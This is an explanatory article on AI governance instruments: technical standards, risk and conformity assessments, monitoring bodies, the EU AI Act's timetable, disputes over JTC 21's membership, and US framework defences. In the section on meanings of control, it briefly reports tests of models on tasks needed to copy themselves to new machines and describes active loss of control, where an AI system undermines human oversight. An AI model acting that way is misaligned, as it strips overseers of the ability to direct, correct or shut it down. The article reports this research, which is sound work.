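# Standards, monitoring bodies and risk assessment in AI governance, and whether they reach control over advanced AI

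## The three instruments and the meaning of control

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it uses three instruments: technical standards, risk assessments, and bodies that monitor or test AI. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists proposals for other tools, including licensing, pauses on development and controls over the inputs to AI. But the first three are the ones in everyday use, and the European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, relies on all of them.

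### What the instruments are

A technical standard is a published document in which a committee, following a recognised procedure, sets out how a product, process or organisation should work or how to measure it. Standards bodies run these committees, and most are private organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN). A European standard on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). It is a harmonised standard, which means that European standards bodies wrote it at the European Commission's request to give technical detail to an EU law. If a company follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the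 standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity.

A risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out what harm an AI system could do. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A company that sells software for sorting job applications might estimate that the software wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in fifty, add a human review of rejections, and estimate again. The risk that remains after the safeguards is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. A conformity assessment is narrower. The seller or an outside body checks that a system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Developers of the most capable models usually assess them against a frontier safety framework, a policy that each developer writes and publishes itself. The framework lists the capabilities that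 the developer treats as dangerous and the steps it will take when a model reaches them.

Monitoring bodies vary in what they can see. An observatory collects and publishes information on AI but has no power over those it observes. A testing institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, is usually part of a government and runs its own tests on models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the UK institute's 2025 results for two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on tasks a model would have to complete to copy itself to new machines. Both models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on the other tasks.

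In theory, the instruments work in sequence. For the job-application software, a standard would set out what to check, such as the gap in rejection rates between equally qualified men and women, and how to measure it. The seller's assessment would apply that measure and record the result. Once employers started using the software, a monitoring body would gather complaints and incidents, or run its own tests, and publish what it found. A public authority would then act on the findings by ordering a repair or taking the product off the market. Only the authority can compel anyone to act, since a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, and a monitoring body's findings are not binding. The sequence also depends heavily on the standard, because without one the seller has to guess what a sufficient check looks like.

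These instruments predate AI, and most of their vocabulary comes from product safety law. Since the 1980s, many EU product laws have set essential safety requirements for products such as toys and lifts and left the details to standards. The manufacturer checks the product, sometimes with an outside inspection body, and puts the CE marking on it. The AI Act keeps the marking, the inspection bodies and the market surveillance authorities that police products after sale. Safety cases come from hazardous industries. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require offshore operators to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an installation is acceptably safe. Some AI developers now write them for models.

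The borrowing from financial supervision is looser. Bank supervisors stay in continuous contact with a small number of very large firms, examine their internal risk models and make them run stress tests. The European Commission's dealings with the developers of the most advanced models look rather similar. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these dealings "technical compliance dialogues", which it has held since 2025.

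### Models, providers and the computing threshold

An AI model is a computer program that processes inputs to predict, classify or generate something, and most models today learn to do this from data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Computing power, or compute, means the chips, software and data centres that developers need to train and run a model. A system is one or more models plus the parts that make them usable, such as a chat interface.

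The AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses a system in the course of its work. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the job applicant, who bears the risk, is neither.

A high-risk system is an AI system whose purpose the Act lists as dangerous to safety or rights. A system can qualify through product law if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. A system can also qualify through its use, because a separate annex lists purposes such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. A 2026 amendment narrowed the product route. A component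 now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so software that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify.

General-purpose models come under different rules because nobody can list their uses in advance. Such a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a working indicator for these models: training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or multiplication), and the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

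The Act classes the most capable of these as general-purpose models with systemic risk and gives their providers extra duties. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold in just under twelve days. Early in 2025 the European Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions, and said that only a handful of companies were developing models of this kind.

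The number is a stand-in for the real test, which is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models on record. That test moves as the leading models improve, whereas the number stays put until the Commission amends it. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. One exclusion matters for what follows: the Act's definition of a general-purpose model does not cover models in use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider must nonetheless notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. (The phrase "systemic risk" has another sense elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society.)

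### The AI Act and its dates

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, which it sorted by risk. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, so the finished law has separate rules for AI systems and for these models. It sorts AI systems into four levels. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems may go on sale if they meet detailed requirements. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, so that people know, for example, when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act does not regulate the rest. The Commission's AI Office enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems.

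In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, or formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed the Parliament on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. Its preamble blames late standards and guidance, and member states that had been slow to set up their authorities. The European standards bodies had missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one that August, as the European Parliament recounts. The dates now run as follows, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

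| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of uses (previously 2 August 2026) |
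| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

For a year, developers of general-purpose models had duties that the Commission could not enforce. The Commission can now request information, impose fines and have a model withdrawn, though it still calls dialogue its first choice. The high-risk rules will take full effect later than the table suggests, because a system already on the market when they start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to sell early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

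### Two meanings of control

People who write about AI policy use the word "control" in two ways. It can refer to which companies, officials or governments decide what happens to an AI system, or to whether anyone can direct the system, correct it and switch it off.

Legal texts on "loss of control" are mostly about control of the machine. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, describes the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets this wording beside that of the international safety report, which describes AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents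 that developers of the most advanced models should report. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which surveys these rules, found no common definition clear enough to act on.

Public bodies also disagree about who is responsible for addressing loss of control. The Korea AI Safety Institute's mandate includes it, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

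Bengio and colleagues add a distinction between active and passive loss of control. It is active when an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human oversight, and passive when people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer steer the outcome, even though no system has evaded anything. Active loss of control requires a capable system, a propensity to use its capabilities against oversight, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The setting is the most ordinary of the three conditions, since it depends on the system's access and permissions and on how critical the things it is connected to are.

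*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense always belongs to someone in particular, and one group may have it in a situation where another has lost it. This explains how control can exist in one of its two everyday meanings but not the other. Suppose a company builds a model that follows its owners' instructions perfectly. The engineers have solved their problem, but everyone outside the company may have less say than before. Conversely, a parliament could hold full legal authority over a model that nobody can reliably shut down.

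According to Chin and colleagues, control also needs a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. Monitoring bodies help with the sensing, and standards and assessments inform the decision. Intervening requires someone who has access to the system or authority over those who do. For an actual model, control breaks down into five questions.

1. Who may develop a model? For the most advanced models the AI Act requires a notification to the Commission. It does not require a licence.
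2. Who holds its weights and computing power? Often this is the developer, together with the companies whose data centres it rents. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, it is everybody with a copy and the hardware to run it.
3. Who may use it? Developers decide this through their terms and their choice of customers, within whatever limits governments set.
4. Who can stop or withdraw it? A company can cut off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot call back copies that others have downloaded.
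5. Can people direct and halt the system itself? Here the answer depends on engineering and on how people deploy the system, and a legal power to order a shutdown is worth little if the shutdown fails.

A common criticism of the three instruments is that they change the rules around AI but not who controls the most advanced systems. On this view, a developer could follow every standard, complete every assessment and admit every tester, and the same few people would still decide what to build, who may use it and when to stop.

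## Who writes AI standards, and how

The experts who write AI standards come from companies, universities, public bodies and campaign groups, though the share from each group is disputed. For decades standards committees attracted little attention because they dealt with matters such as the strength of lift cables. AI standards are more contentious because the EU wants some of them to add technical detail to rules on non-discrimination and other fundamental rights. Harmonised standards and the CE marking had never been used for this before, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*.

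### From proposal to publication

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Its members are countries, each represented by its national standards body, such as Germany's DIN. SC 42 has 45 participating members and 25 observers, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025). Its European counterpart is JTC 21, which CEN and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC) set up in June 2021. JTC 21's official scope, given in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, includes writing its own standards and considering whether to adopt those of SC 42.

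A national body proposes a new standard, such as one for measuring bias in hiring software, and the committee's members vote on whether to take on the work. If they agree, a working group of experts nominated by the national bodies starts drafting. Each country also runs a domestic mirror committee, which reads the drafts and decides the country's position and vote. A company has no vote of its own, but its staff can sit in the working group and on their country's mirror committee.

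Once the draft is stable, a comment period begins, which CEN and CENELEC call the enquiry. Anyone with an interest can comment through a national body, and the working group reviews the comments and revises the text. The draft then goes to a formal vote. In ISO and IEC each country has one vote, and a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. CEN and CENELEC give larger countries' votes more weight. After ratification the national bodies publish the standard and sell copies.

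The committees try to reach consensus before anyone votes. ISO defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition from any important group on a substantial issue, so it doesn't require unanimity. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Quicker routes exist, including one that lets an outside organisation write a specification and bring it to ISO and IEC for approval. But Roberts and Ziosi warn that these routes involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

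### Europe's late standards

The European Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The European Files lists the ten subjects it covered, from risk management and data quality to human oversight and cybersecurity. In June 2025 the Commission replaced it with a new request that matched the final Act and its rules for high-risk systems. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, still missed its extended deadline that August.

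The drafts themselves were part of the trouble. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each should cover. The Commission had also considered whether an international standard could fill one of the gaps. SC 42 had already produced ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI, but the Commission judged it unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management because the two rest on different ideas of risk. ISO's management standards mainly deal with risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act deals with harm to people.

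The committee was also large, with over 160 participants at its May 2025 meeting in Stavanger, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025). Slides for the Council of the EU attribute the delay to the novelty and complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, decided to shorten the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then pass them to the working groups for final comments. There would also be no formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. The boards wanted the standards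 ready by the last quarter of 2026.

The second change can delay the response to a comment. Normally, if somebody points out a flaw during the enquiry, the working group can fix it before countries cast their final votes. On the shortened route, the draft can go straight to publication, and the working group deals with the comment in the next version. Until then, companies would be working to a text with a known flaw.

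Within days, several of the people leading the drafting asked the boards to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that handing the drafts to selected experts broke the organisations' own rules. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The drafts deal with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The objection seems strong on these subjects, because experts disagree about both what counts as fair and how to measure it, and a small group's choices could easily decide the matter.

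A month after the boards' decision, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the EU then moved their date by sixteen months. The standards bodies had given up part of their procedure to meet the earlier date. Even the quality management standard, the furthest along of the set, took almost three and a half years from the original request.

### What standards experts report

Little public information exists on who drafts international standards or which companies follow them. To find out, Roberts and Ziosi, at Oxford, interviewed 50 people. Some write standards, some work for competing organisations such as industry consortia, and others use standards in government or business. The researchers chose people with differing positions because those who write standards have an interest in seeing more of them. They used fairness in large language models, the kind behind chatbots,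 as a test case. An ISO research grant supported the work, although its conclusions are not favourable to ISO.

The interviewees credited the traditional bodies with orderly procedures, wide international membership and a good reputation with governments and industry. Most of them thought that international standards could help make language models fairer. They doubted whether anyone would follow the standards, whether a technical committee could settle questions of value, and whether the work could keep up. They also had concerns about who takes part.

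Few companies adopt AI standards that no law requires. ISO/IEC 42001 is an exception, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services both hold certificates for it. Potential users of other standards face a confusing number of similar documents from industry consortia and government testing institutes. Certification is also a weak incentive, because developers update their models so often that a certificate for a particular model could soon be out of date.

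Questions of value are harder still, because standards committees settle disagreements on technical grounds and fairness is not a purely technical matter. One ISO/IEC report on bias treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal with fairness directly. National laws also differ. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the United States, it is a sign of discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants, a rate below 40% for women would raise suspicion. One interviewee said that deploying a standard built on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

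Participating in standards work takes a lot of time. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another compared experts whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Some large companies also place staff on several national committees at once. Because ISO and IEC give each country one vote, a company that persuades four committees influences four votes. Countries in the Global South often abstain.

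But interviewees described OpenAI and several other developers of advanced models as largely absent from the committees. These companies have no tradition of writing standards, and their products work without them. So the committees may be short of the people who know the most advanced systems best, and the developers have less reason to follow standards they did not help write.

The long procedure is only one reason AI standards are slow to write. Engineers can check software that sorts job applicants into two piles for bias by comparing the results for different groups. Language models are harder to check because they produce text on almost any subject, other companies build products on them, and researchers have not agreed on what a fair result would be. Without that agreement, a body that works by consensus has little to write down. Some interviewees added that efforts to include more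 people had slowed the work further, since newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled.

Roberts and Ziosi consider three responses. The first is to let newer organisations replace the traditional ones, as happened with the internet, where ISO's standards lost out to those of the Internet Engineering Task Force. They doubt this would work for AI. Internet companies needed shared standards for their networks to connect, but standards for fairness or safety mostly protect other people, so companies have less reason to write demanding ones unless somebody pushes them. The second is to use ISO's fast procedures more, which would weaken consensus and still be slower than a consortium.

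They prefer that ISO and similar bodies deal with well-established ("trailing-edge") issues, such as how a company should organise its risk management, while consortia and testing institutes write the detailed methods for evaluating new models, which change quickly. Two non-traditional bodies, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, already have formal links to the ISO/IEC committees, but the testing institutes' links are weak.

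This is sensible advice on speed, but it could make the participation problem worse. The newer bodies work more closely with AI developers, as the researchers note, and several are industry groups. If these bodies write the tests for the most advanced models, developers gain influence over the part of the process that matters most for those models. The study covers a single issue and is not presented as representative of AI standards in general.

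### The dispute over who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, thinks industry already has too much influence over the traditional bodies. *Bias baked in* (2025), the group's report, argues that corporations are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors. By the group's count, 55% of JTC 21's 143 members, or about 79 people, came from companies and consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The group put academia at 16% and civil society at 9% in questions it sent to the European Commission (2025).

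Outsiders cannot easily check these numbers. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so anyone counting has to find each expert's affiliation and decide how to classify it. The European Commission cites a different result, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. In the answers, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two results may be closer than they look, because a self-employed consultant could be counted as industry in one and as an independent in the other. Counting members also ignores how much time each one contributes, so a consultant who works 80 hours a week counts the same as a volunteer who works five.

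In July 2025 the Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission had allowed a closed and unbalanced process. It wanted JTC 21 to publish its minutes, working documents and members' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients. It also asked for better representation of the public. It based most of these requests on the Commission's rules for its own expert groups.

In its reply in February 2026, the Commission rejected the comparison. It said that expert groups advise on policy and their members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, companies that sell AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose expertise it needs. The Commission added that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own internal rules. Under one of those rules, participants who use information from a meeting outside the official minutes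 must not reveal the names or employers of others who attended.

The Commission had more evidence of balance and supervision. It pays for groups that represent the public to take part in all kinds of standards work, with average annual grants of €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. An association for small businesses leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management and quality management. Seven Commission officials are registered as non-voting observers, and the Commission reviews each finished standard before listing it in the Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can object if a listed standard falls short.

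### The right to read a standard

Part of the dispute was about a court judgment. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which rely partly on sales. A lower EU court upheld the refusal.

On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. It held that listed harmonised standards form part of EU law, because following one brings the presumption of conformity and can in practice be the only way to show compliance. It reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law is, and that this public interest overrides the commercial one. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards.

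The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. On its reading, a standard has legal effect only once the Official Journal lists it, so drafts and minutes are not part of the law and the public has no special claim to see them. When the Commission replied to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, the Journal had not yet listed any standard for the AI Act. Anjinho was less sure of this reading. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. A rejected job applicant may therefore one day be entitled to read the standard that the hiring software had to meet, but not to learn which companies argued for a weaker test.

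Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. But she urged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions, which are not binding. She did not rule on whether industry dominates JTC 21, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions and has no authority over CEN or CENELEC.

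### The case for private standards

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), by two legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the fullest defence of private standards. Mueller and Yoo accept many of the criticisms, including the danger that industry captures the process, but argue that critics compare standards with an unattainable ideal. Ideal governance would be democratically accountable, expert, precise, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict. Democratic procedures are slow, precise rules go out of date, and the people who understand the technology best often have interests that differ from the public's. Mueller and Yoo therefore ask the "second-best" question of whether private standards work better than the realistic alternative, which they take to be government regulation such as the AI Act.

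Mueller and Yoo favor voluntary standards for four reasons. Because nobody has to adopt a standard, several can compete, and companies can learn which works best. The people closest to the technology help write the standards. A committee can revise its text without waiting for a legislature. And a standard can apply across borders, which a national law mostly cannot do. Each advantage has a drawback. Companies can ignore a voluntary standard or choose the weakest one, large firms can crowd out everyone else, a committee can settle on a method too early, and governments can turn standards into a geopolitical contest. Mueller and Yoo think well-designed procedures and some government support can keep these drawbacks much smaller than the benefits.

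The comparison with real alternatives is fair, and it helps answer complaints that no committee could satisfy. The precedent is weaker. Mueller and Yoo draw on the success of standards for the internet, mobile networks and encryption, many of which existed so that different companies' products could work together. Roberts and Ziosi's distinction applies here, because a phone maker has to follow the network standard for its phones to make calls, while an AI developer can ignore a fairness standard and still sell its product.

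The European record does not obviously support the claim about speed, either. The AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to adoption, and the quality management standard took slightly longer from request to publication. Mueller and Yoo could reasonably answer that JTC 21 is a poor test of their proposal, because it writes standards at a government's request and those standards carry legal weight, which gives everyone more reason to fight over the wording. A purely voluntary standard would probably be quicker to write, but it would lack the legal weight that gives companies their main reason to follow it.

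## How a standard takes legal effect, and what it leaves out

A voluntary standard gains legal weight if a law refers to it, a public authority approves it or a customer writes it into a contract. How much protection this gives depends on what the standard covers. Many AI standards address how a company organises its work and contain few requirements for the product itself.

### What a certificate covers

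A management system standard sets out how an organisation should run itself, including who is responsible for what, which policies it needs and how it corrects mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main one for AI. Process standards describe how to do a particular job. ISO/IEC 23894, for example, gives guidance on managing AI risks. Measurement and testing standards give engineers a common method, so that others can compare their results. ISO/IEC TS 4213 does this for classification, which means sorting items into categories, such as suitable and unsuitable job applicants. It describes how to calculate and report error rates but does not set a maximum.

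To certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor from a certification body reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether staff follow those documents. The company chooses what the certificate covers, which may be only part of its business. It needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, a method for assessing risks, and assessments of how its systems affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns, and the company explains in writing which it applies and why it leaves out the rest. At a company that sells software for screening job applicants, the auditor might ask for the latest risk assessment, the name of the person who approved it, and proof that somebody dealt with the problems listed in it. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each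 year.

An auditor certifying a company against ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to run the model. The standard contains no maximum error rate, and the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the company accepts a ten-point gap between the selection rates of men and women, records the decision and reviews it every quarter, the auditor can question the reasoning but has no number in the standard to enforce. The company may also replace the model several times between audits. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a company keeps records and has put somebody in charge, which helps when something goes wrong, but weak evidence about how any particular model behaves.

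### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. It applies in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It elaborates on Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and several other subjects. The Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose, so a certificate to that standard is no substitute.

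The draft went out for public comment on 30 October 2025 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18286*, 2026). According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including the trade unions' confederation and a network of equality bodies, could comment alongside the national standards bodies. The technical boards had just approved a shortened procedure, but EN 18286 still went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026.

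CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and published it that month. The European Commission then listed it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and the listing took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). (The October publication date that the European Parliament gives is the date of the listing.)

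Once a standard is listed, providers that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, this moves the burden of proof to public authorities. An inspector then has to show that a provider's procedures do not satisfy the law, whereas otherwise the provider would have to show that they do. Providers may still use a different method, but they have to justify it themselves. Each listed standard has an annex matching its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers.

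The law's wording does not fit this first standard well. *Article 40* of the Act attaches the presumption to the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 and to the duties of general-purpose model providers. The duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, in the next section. The European Union's 2026 amendment mentions a presumption for both sections where it requires the Commission to request further standards, but it left the original sentence in Article 40 unchanged. An authority is unlikely to disregard a standard that the Commission has listed, though a court may one day have to decide how far the presumption extends.

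The more practical limit is that EN 18286 covers only one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. Standards on the other nine, including accuracy, human oversight and datasets, were still in development in October 2026. A provider can therefore be presumed to meet the legal requirements for quality management before any standard offers a similar presumption for the accuracy of its software.

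### Software that screens job applicants

From 2 December 2027, a company that wants to sell new software for screening job applicants in the EU will have to complete a conformity assessment first. The assessment cannot produce the evidence it depends on. As *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a guide to the procedure, points out, the quality management system and the technical documentation must already exist. The main documents are these:

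| Document | What it would contain for this software | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management procedures | Who approves a release, how staff test it, how they handle complaints | The provider |
| Technical documentation | Intended purpose, design, training data, risk management, test results | The provider; an authority on request |
| Instructions for use | Known limits, expected accuracy, how a recruiter should review a rejection | The provider; the employer relies on them |
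| Post-market monitoring plan | How the provider will collect data on the software's performance after sale | The provider; an authority on request |
| Declaration of conformity | A signed statement that the software meets the requirements | An authority on request |
| Entry in the EU database | The provider's name, the software's purpose and its status | Anyone can read it |

Smaller companies may provide the technical documentation in a simplified form, for which the Commission must design a template. The 2026 amendment extended this option from small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones, called small mid-caps.

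The provider then carries out the check that Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces from the Act. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan are consistent with that documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs the declaration, registers the software and adds the CE marking, which can be digital.

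*Article 43* of the Act prescribes an internal check by the company, with no outside examination required before sale, for seven of the eight areas on the list of high-risk uses, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. The exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where a provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

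When no standard exists, a company that sells facial recognition must therefore bring in an outside assessor, but a company that sells hiring software still assesses itself, against legal requirements that no standard has explained. This seems backwards for job applicants, since a provider without a standard has more room to choose a lenient test.

As a possible remedy, the Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment protects people and whether there are enough notified bodies. Notified bodies have limited capacity, and a rushed check by someone who does not understand the software might add little. But a provider that assesses itself has an interest in passing. An employer could easily mistake the CE marking on hiring software for official approval, when it is the seller's own declaration.

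AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the product's own assessment procedure. Under the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer does not need an outside assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI component. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards. To use this option, a manufacturer must also have applied standards, or the Commission's substitute, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those standards exist, manufacturers effectively cannot use the option for products that the Act classes as high-risk.

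The first outside check on the hiring software may come after the sale, from a market surveillance authority. The authority can demand the documentation and, if the software breaks the rules, order the provider to correct or withdraw it. It can do this despite a presumption of conformity, but it then needs evidence that the software meets the standard and still breaks the rules. The provider must also repeat its own assessment after any substantial modification. For software that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

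### If standards are missing or inadequate

The Commission can write its own substitute for harmonised standards, called common specifications, which bring the same presumption of conformity. *Article 41* of the Act allows this only if the Commission has first asked the European standards bodies for a standard, and either the bodies refused the request, they missed the deadline, the standard does not do enough to protect fundamental rights, or it does not match the request. The Official Journal must also not already list a standard on the subject, and the Commission must not expect to list one within a reasonable period.

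The Commission must consult an advisory forum while it drafts the specifications, and representatives of the member states vote on them. Providers may use another method, but they must justify it as at least equivalent. If a harmonised standard on the same subject later appears in the Journal, the Commission must repeal the specifications that overlap with it.

The committees missed the deadline for the high-risk standards, which met the first part of this test. The second part was harder to meet while they were still drafting, and the EU chose to postpone the high-risk rules instead. Job applicants therefore have to wait longer for the Act's main protections.

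Common specifications could address one of the complaints about private standards, since public officials would write the text and governments would vote on it. But the Commission's staff would face the same technical disagreements as the committees, probably with less expertise. The power to issue common specifications may be most useful as a threat, because it gives companies on the committees a reason to finish before the Commission writes the rules itself.

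### Voluntary frameworks in American law

The United States has no counterpart to the Official Journal's list for AI. Instead, some states give companies a legal advantage for following a voluntary framework, usually the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. The framework organizes a company's work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

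Texas made the framework part of a legal defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, including building or deploying it with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it both discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

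Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, contained a similar defence that named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The law covered hiring decisions, so an employer using the applicant-screening software could have relied on the defence after finding and correcting a violation. But legislators postponed the law before it took effect, so Texas is the safer example of a defence that companies can use. Montana instead imposes a duty, and since 2025 has required operators that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that takes account of such frameworks. Such defences are older than AI law. In 2018 Ohio gave companies one against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they followed a recognised cybersecurity framework.

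These defences give the company more discretion than the European presumption does. In the EU, officials review a standard before it gains legal effect. The Texas law accepts the latest version of NIST's document, whatever it contains, and does not list the other frameworks that qualify. Nobody has to check the company's choice until the state's attorney general brings a case. The NIST framework is also hard to use as evidence, because it mostly lists broad outcomes and NIST does not certify anyone against it.

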